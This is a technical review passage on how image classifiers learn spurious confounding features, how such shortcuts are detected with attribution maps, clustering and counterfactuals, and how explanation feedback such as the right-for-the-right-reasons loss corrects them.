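The remaining kind of graph plots many models as points, with accuracy on familiar images on the horizontal axis and accuracy on shifted images on the vertical axis. If the points form a rising line, a builder can improve accuracy on shifted images by improving accuracy on familiar ones.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found such lines for many pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. They tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, which turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 97.7 per cent about 2. A straight line then accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation among 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set of small photographs, 99.6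 per cent on a re-collected ImageNet test set, and 98.4 per cent on satellite images from later years. Models were less accurate on the shifted data, but their ranking hardly changed. Longer training, more images and different settings moved models along the line.

An exception was Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue in which the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the shifted images came from a hospital whose images were not used in training. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on familiar images scored from about 50 to 95 per cent on the shifted images. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

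A little arithmetic shows how both results can occur. Suppose a bird classifier follows the background on a share r of images and uses the bird on the rest, where it is right with probability b. If a share a of the test images are aligned, then

accuracy = a × r + b × (1 − r)

If b is 95 per cent and a is 98 per cent on familiar images, raising r from 0 to 1 raises accuracy on those images from 95 to 98 per cent but lowers accuracy on a balanced set from 95 to 50 per cent. Models that differ only in r therefore lie on a line that falls 45 points in balanced accuracy as familiar accuracy rises 3 points. Models that differ only in b lie on a rising line, because recognising birds better raises accuracy on both sets. The trend across a real collection of models depends on whether r or b varies more.

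Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases where out-of-distribution (OOD) performance falls as in-distribution (ID) performance rises. They list five patterns, the first four of which Wenzel and colleagues had already reported in a large study.

| Pattern across models | Teney and colleagues' explanation |
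|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild |
| Vertical line | Several rules fit the familiar data equally well but differ on shifted data |
| Low horizontal line | The shift is so severe that no model copes |
| No clear trend | Several rules fit, and models also differ on familiar data |
| Falling line | The best rule for familiar data is a worse rule for shifted data |

On Camelyon17, the team retrained only the last layer of ten trained networks for one to ten epochs, with ten random starts each. Within nearly every network, more epochs slightly raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it at the new hospital. As in the bird example, accuracy on familiar data varied very little. To widen the range, the team trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features as others in the set. Accuracy at the new hospital then rose with accuracy on familiar data up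 to a peak and clearly fell after it.

Teney and colleagues also explained why others had missed this. When they plotted only their standard models trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks on one graph, the falling lines merged into a vertical one. They found inverse trends, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data clearly peaked at different epochs. They do not estimate how common such cases are, which they say is difficult.

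Later work questions whether a rising line is reassuring, because the line can rise even when the confounding rule is present. In the formula, relying more on the background lowers accuracy only if a is smaller than b. If 97 per cent of the shifted images are still aligned, following the background raises accuracy on the shifted set too, and the line rises. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks have this problem, since their shifted sets do not change the correlations in a harmful way.

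Averaging can have the same effect within a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar images did worse. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the shifted images. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes a chest X-ray example in which some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 per cent of patients at a second hospital, although their average performance there was high. A search for such subsets will turn up some by luck, but the team found that the images in them were coherent in content, which makes luck a less likely explanation. A rising line over a whole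 test set is therefore weak evidence that no confounding rule exists.

### Why familiar validation images miss the failure

Delzer and Bender designed their datasets to resemble a medical project with few images. Each dataset has 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and the confounder accompanies its usual class 98 per cent of the time. Each of the two minority groups therefore has eight training images and two validation images. They trained a ResNet-18 from random parameters for up to 300 epochs and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, as many developers would.

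| Task (confounder) | Training | Familiar validation | Average group accuracy, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 100.0% | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling (opacity of a watermark) | 89.8% | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 100.0% | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 100.0% | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |

The hair-colour network had the lowest validation accuracy and was by far the least dependent on its confounder, gender. Recognising gender requires combining many smaller cues, such as beards, eyebrows and make-up, so the network had less to gain from learning to do it. The tissue network had the highest validation accuracy and failed on most conflicting images. Scores from different tasks are not strictly comparable, but nobody could have predicted the last two columns from the first two.

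For the squares, a validation accuracy of 97.5 per cent means five errors in 200 images. The average group accuracy was 49.7 per cent, which is possible only if the network misclassified all four conflicting images and one aligned image. A network that had learned the square perfectly would have gained at most 2.5 points of validation accuracy, and one that had learned it imperfectly could easily have scored lower than the background rule, as the bird-only rule did in the waterbird example.

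Delzer and Bender also made versions with a single minority group, in which the confounder is evenly split in one class and 98 to 2 in the other. A rule that labels an image "bright square" only when both the square and the background are bright would score 99 per cent on familiar images, 75 per cent on a balanced set and 0 per cent on the minority group. Their network scored 92.0, 68.1 and 12.0 per cent respectively. The average looks much less alarming than with two minority groups, but the network still misclassified 88 per cent of bright squares against dark backgrounds.

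Labelling the validation images by group and choosing the model with the best average group accuracy is a poor remedy when each minority group has only two images, because a group's measured accuracy can then only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A classifier that is right on 30 per cent of a minority group has a 9 per cent chance of getting both images right, and among 20 such classifiers with independent errors, there is about an 85 per cent chance that at least one will. A much better classifier, right on 80 per cent of the group, has a 36 per cent chance of getting at least one of the two images wrong.

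The tissue network, for example, made two validation errors, both in one minority group, so it scored perfectly on the other. On the much larger test set, its accuracy on that other group was only about 12 per cent, assuming its accuracy on the two big groups was again close to 100 per cent. The problem continued when Delzer and Bender tried to correct their networks. For one correction on a hair-colour dataset, the validation score was highest when they applied it at the first layer, but the test score was highest at the sixth.

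*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already argued that a method for generalising to new sources is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose among the models it produces. In its comparison on seven datasets under consistent conditions, carefully implemented standard training did as well as the specialised methods. Teney and colleagues add that choosing models by familiar accuracy can also distort research. They cite a benchmark study that tuned every method for familiar accuracy, which left only models scoring 98 to 99 per cent, and then reported no correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy. The tuning had excluded any model with a better rule but lower familiar accuracy.

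*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared programs that estimate accuracy on shifted images without labels, and found that they fail on datasets whose groups have a strong spurious correlation with the class. The researchers repeated the test on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using one class at a time. These subsets have no strong spurious correlation, and the estimates ranked performance on them fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

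## How can people tell which rule a classifier uses?

People can correct a confounding rule only if they can find it. To look for it, they test the classifier on chosen images, map which parts of an image affected its answer, or examine how an image would have to change for the answer to change. They use these methods because they cannot read the rule directly from a network's millions of parameters.

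### Testing on chosen images

The most direct test uses images in which the object and the background point to different labels. If a classifier labels nearly every waterbird on land as a landbird, it is relying on the background. But someone has to suspect the background first, and then find or make enough of these images.

One way to tell which rule a classifier uses is to edit images and see whether its answers change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs to which they had added artificial confounders, such as a hospital tag on images of one class. To measure a classifier's reliance on the tag, they pasted it into untagged images that the classifier had assigned to other classes and calculated the share that switched to the tag's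 class. They treated a classifier as confounded if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every confounder they tested.

### Attribution maps

Attribution maps require no new images, but the methods for computing them differ in what they count as a region's contribution.

Input gradients measure how much the class score would change if a single pixel changed slightly. A map of their sizes, |∂score/∂pixel|, is often speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

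Grad-CAM uses a late layer of a convolutional network, where each channel is a coarse grid showing where some pattern occurs in the image. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, then adds the weighted channels together and keeps only the positive values to produce a blurry heatmap.

LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. It hides random combinations of patches, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each patch's weight in that model is its value on the map.

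Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse photographs, passes the output score back through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed, so the shares assigned to the pixels add up to the output score.

The two-weight model shows how these definitions differ. Suppose the weights are 1 and 3, the core input is 1 and the confounder input is 3, so the score is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. The input gradients are 1 and 3, while relevance propagation divides the score into 1 and 9. On a conflicting image, where the confounder input is −3, the gradients are still 1 and 3, but the relevances are 1 and −9. Only the relevance map shows that the confounder pushed the score towards the wrong class. Both maps are correct, because gradients describe the effect of a small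 change in each input, while relevances divide up the score.

Maps can also be misleading about the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of images containing the tag with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, scoring their similarity so that 1 means identical. For confounded classifiers, the closest match came from guided backpropagation, a variant of input gradients that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. It scored 0.76 to 0.88 across the three tasks, compared with 0.47 to 0.79 for three other gradient methods. But it also highlighted the tag most strongly in normal classifiers, which did not rely on the tag. Earlier research had found that guided backpropagation maps hardly depend on the network's later layers.

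The other methods gave false alarms too. On dog photographs, plain input gradients scored 0.71 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that did not. A highlighted tag is therefore only a reason to run an editing test, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they cut the source tag out of the horse photographs.

### What maps cannot easily show

A map shows where the evidence is, so it helps little when the confounder covers the whole image. In the tissue images, a hospital's colour cast affects every pixel, including those in cancer cells. Adebayo and colleagues tested a similar case by blurring the background of one class. On the same similarity scale, the maps of classifiers that relied on the blur scored only 0.13 to 0.35.

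A map also doesn't show which property of a region the classifier used. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 1,507 microscope images of follicles, the structures in an ovary that each contain an egg cell. The task is to separate "primordial" follicles from "growing" ones by the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles are usually larger, so a rule based only on size would correctly classify 82 per cent of the images. A map could highlight the follicle whether the classifier used its size or its cell layers.

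Bender and colleagues add that maps cannot highlight the absence of a feature. Suppose a classifier has an input that is 3 when a photograph has a source tag and 0 when it doesn't, and it multiplies this input by 3, so that a tag adds 9 points to the "horse" score. On a photograph without the tag, relevance propagation gives the input a contribution of 3 × 0 = 0. The map is therefore blank where the tag would be, even though the missing 9 points may be the whole reason the classifier did not label the photograph "horse".

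### Clustering many maps

A person who inspects maps one at a time can also miss a rule that applies to only some images. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to search a whole dataset for such rules. It computes a map for every image in a class, usually shrinks the maps, and links each one to the maps most similar to it. It then uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing these links to give each map a few coordinates, so that closely linked maps are close together. A person looks at the clusters and decides what the images in each have in common.

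By clustering the maps, the team found that their neural network was using the padding around aeroplanes. They had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand, but the aeroplane maps fell into clearly separate clusters. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applied SpRAy to handwritten digits with an artificial colour confounder, and the maps split clearly for the models that had learned to use the colour.

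Delzer and Bender used SpRAy for the harder task of labelling every image by its confounder. Several correction methods need these labels. SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine dataset variants. The nine were the follicle dataset and two versions each of the squares, smiling, hair-colour and tissue tasks, one with two minority groups and one with a single minority group.

| Task | Two minority groups | One minority group |
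|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Usable | Usable |
| Smiling | Usable | Not usable |
| Blond hair | Not usable | Not usable |
| Cancer in tissue | Not usable | Usable |
| Follicles (original data) | Usable | – |

(One sentence of their text names the other smiling version as the one they dropped, but their label counts and results agree with this table.)

Even "usable" labels could be poor. In the smiling task, SpRAy put 30 images into one minority group, but only 6 belonged there. It put 12 into the other minority group, and 7 belonged there. The labels were consistently accurate only for the squares.

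One likely cause is that, except in the follicle data, each minority group had only ten images across the training and validation sets, perhaps too few to form a recognisable pattern. SpRAy also picked up other features, grouping some tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear only in healthy samples, and hair-colour images by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these as failures because they were looking for colour cast and gender. The bar and the background would have been useful leads for someone without a particular confounder in mind, although nobody tested whether the networks relied on them.

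The five successes also depended on already knowing the confounder. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. For some datasets they found acceptable clusters only after trying many settings, including which layer of the network to take the maps from. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced the results.

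### Several patterns from one confounder

A confounder can affect different regions in different images, and a single average map would hide this. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method that separates these patterns. The method compares maps from three networks: the one under inspection, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the confounder itself.

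The method divides each map into a grid and ranks the squares by their attribution. It then takes the other two networks' ranks, subtracts the part that the balanced network's ranks can predict, and correlates the remainders. Squares that raise this correlation suggest that the inspected network relies on the same regions as the network that recognises the confounder. The method does the same for the regions shared with the balanced network, and sorts the combined maps into recurring patterns, eight by default. One image can express several patterns.

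In the hair-colour task, the network misclassified nine of the ten images that most strongly expressed one pattern. Eight of the ten people pictured were blond and nine were male. Across five datasets, the 20 per cent of held-out images ranked riskiest using the patterns contained much more than 20 per cent of the errors.

The evidence that the maps isolate the confounder is weaker. Covering the supposed shortcut regions narrowed the accuracy gap between groups in some cases and widened it in others. A square can also raise the correlation because it has unexpectedly little weight in both networks. The method needs images labelled by the confounder to train two of its networks, so it can only show where an already known confounder acts.

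### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows what would have to change for the classifier to give a different label. For example, a program might alter a photograph of an unsmiling person as little as possible until the classifier labels it "smiling". If the person is now smiling, the classifier used the mouth. If the face is the same but a watermark in the corner is bolder, it used the watermark.

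The two-weight model shows why small changes tend to expose the confounder. If the program may change only one input, it would have to move the core input from 1 to −9 to bring the score from 10 to zero, but the confounder input only from 3 to about −0.33.

With a real network, the smallest change is usually a faint pattern of noise, called an adversarial example, from which a person can learn nothing. Programs therefore use a generative model, trained to produce realistic images, to keep the altered picture plausible. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which Delzer and Bender used, also limits each alteration to a single feature. When it makes several counterfactuals from one photograph, it blocks the features it has already changed, so each new picture must change a different one.

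Bender and colleagues show examples for confounders that maps handle badly. Before correction, the program changed the brightness of the background behind a square and the size of a follicle. In the hair-colour task it added or removed make-up, which is more specific than "gender", the label researchers use for this confounder. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often a person would find an unknown confounder this way.

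The generative model also limits what people can see. Delzer and Bender trained theirs on the same confounded images as the classifier. Except in the follicle data, each minority group had only eight training images, and a model trained on few examples of a combination of features may draw it badly. According to Bender and colleagues, several other counterfactual programs favour features that cover few pixels, or fail to produce an image that changes the classifier's answer. Finding no suspicious counterfactual is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is sound.

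Someone must still judge whether the changed feature matters, which can take expert knowledge. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a COVID-19 project in which radiologists looked at maps of lung images and decided whether the model relied on irrelevant features, such as arrows, side markers and image borders. The researchers then generated counterfactuals with a different COVID-19 status, which showed both relevant and spurious features.

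### Searching ImageNet by hand

All these methods still leave a person with a lot to inspect if there are many classes. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, reduced the work for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to about 13 hours. They studied a network trained to resist adversarial noise, whose second-to-last layer outputs 2,048 numbers per image. For each class, they multiplied these numbers by their weights in the class score. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of data varies, to rewrite the score as a sum:

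class score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈

Each α is the contribution of one component. For hummingbirds, one component responded to bird feeders, which appear in 15 per cent of the class's training images.

A machine-learning researcher then looked at ten components per class. For each component, the researcher saw the five training images with the highest α, their Grad-CAM maps, and a synthetic image made by altering a plain grey picture to raise α. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently contained that thing, and the maps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class and gave 337 spurious components. After a second person checked them all, 322 remained, in 230 classes. They included graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus for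 koalas and jets of water for fireboats.

The team confirmed examples with real photographs that contained the confounder but no object of the class. Four networks classified feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", even in some pictures with a bee, which has its own ImageNet class, on the feeder. The team built a test set from such images, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 confounders. The score is an AUC, which here is the chance that a photograph of the class object gets a higher probability for that class than a photograph of the confounder alone.

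| Network | Training images | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained to resist noise | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 0.910 |
| EVA-G/14 | Other large collections, then 1,000 classes | 0.919 |

More varied training data evidently helped these networks, which date from 2023 or earlier, but did not remove the problem. It may have helped partly because some confounders, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, are classes of their own in the larger ImageNet. The team deliberately made the test hard by keeping only photographs that had already misled at least two of four networks, so the scores do not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary photographs.

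The spurious features that labellers found depended on what they were shown. An earlier search showed people the five most influential single neurons for each class instead of components. It used looser criteria and reported more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes, but missed the bird feeder. The top hummingbird neurons all responded to similar pictures, and none revealed the feeder.

### Can people find a confounder that nobody suspected?

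Neuhaus and colleagues' labellers found confounders without a list of what to look for, which shows that people can find unsuspected ones. Nobody knows how many they missed, because ImageNet has no complete list of confounders. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the confounder themselves.

They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each person rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose who would be warned about possible confounders. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

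- **SmoothGrad maps.**
- **Concept scores**, which measure how sensitive a class score is to a feature that someone has specified with example images.
- **Influential training images**, ranked by their estimated effect on the prediction.

The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Confounded classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Confounded classifier, warning |
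|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, those who saw explanations gave the confounded classifier a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, compared with 4 from those who saw none. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned people to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected it.

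The explanations had some effect. People who had not been warned rated the confounded classifier a point below the normal one when they saw maps or concept scores. When they saw influential training images, they rated both classifiers 3, which looks more like general caution than detection of the confounder. Ratings are also an indirect measure of detection, since a person can notice a confounder and still think the classifier is good enough to use.

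Choosing what to look at is part of the difficulty. A map of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag, and a concept score for "tag" exists only if someone thinks to test for tags. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise using maps to check for a specific suspected feature, on images that contain it and for the class it accompanies.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a common scale for comparing different kinds of explanation when the confounder is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. Specialists have also discovered confounders that no one had suspected, such as the source tag on the horse photographs and the padding around the aeroplanes. But they were studying classifiers closely, and failed searches are rarely published, so these discoveries are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would succeed.

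## How does feedback on explanations change what a classifier learns?

Training a classifier on more correctly labeled images is a poor way to correct a confounding rule, because most of the labels agree with the rule. When people give feedback on explanations, they add information that the labels lack by marking the part of an image that should not have mattered. Further training then makes the classifier less sensitive to that part.

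### Why correcting answers is weak

When a person labels a photograph of a waterbird on water, the background rule and the bird rule both predict "waterbird", so the label doesn't show which rule is right. The label changes almost nothing if the classifier already classified the image correctly. If the classifier got it wrong, the label may strengthen the background rule. In the two-weight model, each training step on an aligned image adds three times as much to the confounder weight as to the core weight.

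Only an image for which the two rules give different answers can distinguish them. If 2 per cent of images are like this and people label randomly chosen images, they will need 1/0.02 = 50 labels on average to reach the first one. The chance that the first 50 labels include none is 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰). If the correlation is perfect, the collection contains no such images, so labelling more of it will not help.

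Choosing which images to label can reduce the number of labels needed. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, requested labels for the images on which a network was least confident. On Waterbirds, where the background conflicts with the type of bird in 5 per cent of the training images, a pretrained network picked conflicting images far more often than random selection did. It needed a fifth as many labels to match the final accuracy of random selection. Networks without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. Selection methods can find conflicting images only if the collection contains some.

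In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained a network on images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours, where either of two rules was enough to separate the classes. In one class, the four corner pixels were the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule from every random start. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead, although the labels stayed the same.

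### The loop of explanatory interactive learning

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) turned feedback on explanations into a repeated exchange between a person and a classifier, now called explanatory interactive learning. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides this exchange into four steps: select, explain, obtain and revise.

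The first step is to select an image at random, by hand or by the classifier's uncertainty. Selecting by uncertainty tends to turn up images that the classifier gets wrong, which suits ordinary labelling. But the classifier also applies a confounding rule to images it gets right, so a person should see some of those too.

The program then shows the classifier's answer with an explanation, usually an attribution map. Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, uses LIME and shows only the few most influential parts of the image.

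What the person does next depends on the answer and the explanation:

- If both are right, the person does nothing.
- If the answer is wrong, the person gives the correct label. CAIPI does not require a correction of the explanation in this case.
- If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that the explanation wrongly highlights.

Ordinary labelling cannot handle the last case. In the revise step, the program converts the marks into a form that training can use and retrains the classifier. The loop repeats with another image until the budget runs out or the classifier is good enough.

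Teso and Kersting tested whether explanations help people notice a wrong rule. They told 17 students the correct rule for classifying nine-pixel images, then showed them a classifier's answers over several rounds of training. With no explanations, 35 per cent believed the classifier had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65 per cent when explanations eventually highlighted the right pixels, and fell to 12 per cent when they did not, although the answers were identical. The task was easy because the students knew the rule and had only nine pixels to look at.

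They also gave no corrections. In the experiments that tested corrections, Teso and Kersting used a simulated teacher, a program that marked every irrelevant part correctly. Such programs are common in this research, so many results on "human feedback" show how a classifier responds to perfect marks but provide little evidence about whether people would give them.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

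The best-known way to use the marks is the loss that Ross and colleagues proposed:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σₙ Σ_d [A_nd × ∂(Σ_k log ŷ_nk)/∂x_nd]² + λ₂ × Σᵢ θᵢ²

The prediction loss is the usual cross-entropy. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if a person marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, x_nd is the pixel's value, and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k. The derivative is the rate at which the sum of the log probabilities over the classes changes with the pixel's value. The term squares these derivatives and adds them up over the marked pixels, which penalises the network for being sensitive to those pixels. The last term penalises large parameters θ, which makes the network's output vary more smoothly.

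Ross and colleagues could instead have encouraged large gradients in the relevant region. They decided against it because even a good classifier may have small gradients there when an image is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

The two-weight model shows how the penalty works. Here the derivative for the confounder input is (1 − 2p) × w_s, where p is the predicted probability of class +1. Its size approaches that of w_s as the model becomes confident, so λ × w_s² is a reasonable simplification. With the core weight held at 1, the loss on an aligned image is

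log(1 + e^(−(1 + 3w_s))) + λ × w_s²

The confounder weight settles where the two terms balance:

3 / (1 + e^(1 + 3w_s)) = 2λ × w_s

| λ | Confounder weight | Margin, aligned image | Margin, conflicting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 3.04 | −1.04 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 1.11 | 0.89 |

Without the penalty, the confounder weight is 3 for a core weight of 1, and the margin on a conflicting image is −8. With λ = 1, the margin is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, so the model classifies the image correctly even though it has never trained on a conflicting one.

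The core feature now outweighs the confounder, but the confounder still affects the prediction. If the bird were partly hidden and the core input were 0.5 instead of 1, the margin would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and the model would be wrong again. Further training helps because the penalty does not stop the core weight from growing. By the time the core weight reaches 3, the confounder weight has fallen to about 0.06. The penalty thus counteracts the gradient starvation that the confounder causes.

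Choosing λ is difficult because selecting for accuracy on validation images that share the confounder would lead to a small λ, which leaves the rule in place. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the prediction loss and the penalty are roughly equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger λ the penalty outweighed the prediction loss so much that the network did no better than guessing.

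Feedback can change the network's rule even when people mark only a small share of the images. On the coloured-pixel images, the network switched rules after the researchers had marked about 1,000 images, or 5 per cent of the collection. When every training batch included some marked images, marking 50 was enough. With intermediate settings, the network often used a mixture of both rules.

The marks have to separate the confounder from the core feature. A hospital's colour cast covers the whole image, so a person would have to mark every pixel, and the penalty would then reduce the classifier's sensitivity to everything, including the cancer cells.

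### Penalties on other explanations

Later methods keep the form of this loss but replace the input gradient with another measure of importance. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) apply the penalty at the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses for its maps. The units there respond to larger patterns than single pixels. They used this version on a network meant to recognise diseased sugar beet leaves that instead relied on the nutrient jelly under them. The layer's grid is coarse, so a mark around a small object can also cover whatever shares its grid square.

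*Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if its training data changed slightly. They argue that input gradients treat the model as fixed, while the purpose of a correction is to change it. In their experiments, influence functions corrected the classifier in considerably less training time than input gradients did.

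In *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues use contextual decomposition, which splits a class score, layer by layer, into a part β that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part γ that comes from everything else. A person sets a target for β, usually zero, and the penalty is λ × |β − target|. They applied this method to photographs of skin. About half of the benign cases had a coloured patch beside the lesion, but none of the cancers did. A program found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to mark thousands of images by hand.

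Training with contextual decomposition also takes less memory, because β comes from the ordinary forward calculation, whereas reducing a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. Contextual decomposition can also handle a confounder that no outline could separate from the object. To stop a network from recognising digits by their colour, Rieger and colleagues set the target for each individual pixel to zero, so the network could use only combinations of pixels, such as the shape of a stroke.

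They report that the plain gradient penalty made the skin classifier worse, and conclude that it does not help with complex features. The comparison was not quite fair to the penalty, because memory limits forced them to train with small batches and kept them from searching widely for good settings.

### Rewarding the right region

A person can also mark what the classifier should use. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applied this kind of feedback to networks that answer written questions about images. These networks often answer from the question alone, for instance by answering "yellow" when asked the colour of any banana. The feedback came from real people, who had sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer the question. It covered about 6 per cent of the training data.

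Selvaraju and colleagues' method, HINT, ranks the regions of an image twice, once by how much people used them and once by the gradient of the correct answer's score. When the rankings disagree about a pair of regions, HINT adds the difference between the two regions' gradients to the loss. An earlier approach trained the network's "attention", a set of internal weights on image regions, to match maps of the regions people used. In Selvaraju and colleagues' tests, this made the attention more human-like but did not make the network rely less on the question, because later layers could still compute an answer without using the image.

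Friedrich and colleagues point out that rewarding a network for using the right region does not guarantee that it avoids the wrong one. In the two-weight model, the gradients are the weights, so a ranking loss is satisfied once the core weight exceeds the confounder weight. With a core weight of 1 and a confounder weight of 0.9, the ranking is correct, but the margin on a conflicting image is 1 − 2.7 = −1.7. Friedrich and colleagues add that people often find it harder to specify the right reason than to recognise a wrong one.

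Evidence also suggests that HINT's gains had little to do with the human maps. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with useless maps. They tested the models on a set with a different mix of answers from the training set, so that guessing from the question would fail.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No maps | 40.1% |
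| Human maps | 48.2% |
| Inverted maps, rewarding irrelevant regions | 48.0% |
| Random maps | 48.1% |

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the improvement to a general disturbance of training, which weakened the network's tendency to answer from the question alone. Training accuracy fell from 84.0 to 73.9 per cent with the human maps, and by slightly more with the useless ones. A crude alternative, which pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1 per cent of the training data, reached 48.9 per cent test accuracy. Tests of explanation feedback should therefore include a run with random marks.

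### Adding counterexamples

CAIPI adds training images and does not change the loss. When a person marks part of an image as irrelevant, the program makes several copies with the same label and alters that part in each. It can fill the part with random values, change it to some other value, or replace it with the same part of another image from the same class. The last option does not help if every image in the class has the confounder, because the replacement will contain it too.

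The effect is easy to see in the two-weight model. An image of class +1 has a core input of 1 and a confounder input of 3, and its altered copy has 1 and −3. If the model must give both the same margin, then

w_c + 3w_s = w_c − 3w_s

and the confounder weight has to be zero. Teso and Kersting use the same reasoning for linear classifiers in general. A set of counterexamples approximates a rule that the marked feature must have no weight.

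A few copies per image are usually enough. Suppose the confounder predicts the class perfectly and a program adds copies in which the confounder's sign is random. The confounder still matches the class by chance in half the copies, so the share of images where it matches falls from 100 per cent to 75 per cent with one copy per image, 62.5 per cent with three and 58 per cent with five. Schramowski and colleagues found similarly diminishing returns on pictures of clothing with a grey patch whose shade indicated the class. Test accuracy was 48 per cent without corrections, 82 per cent with one copy, and 85 per cent with either three or five.

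Counterexamples work with any kind of classifier, but not equally well. Teso and Kersting tested them on the coloured pixels with two linear classifiers, one of which was biased towards rules that use few inputs. That classifier moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported. The other, without this bias, continued to use both rules.

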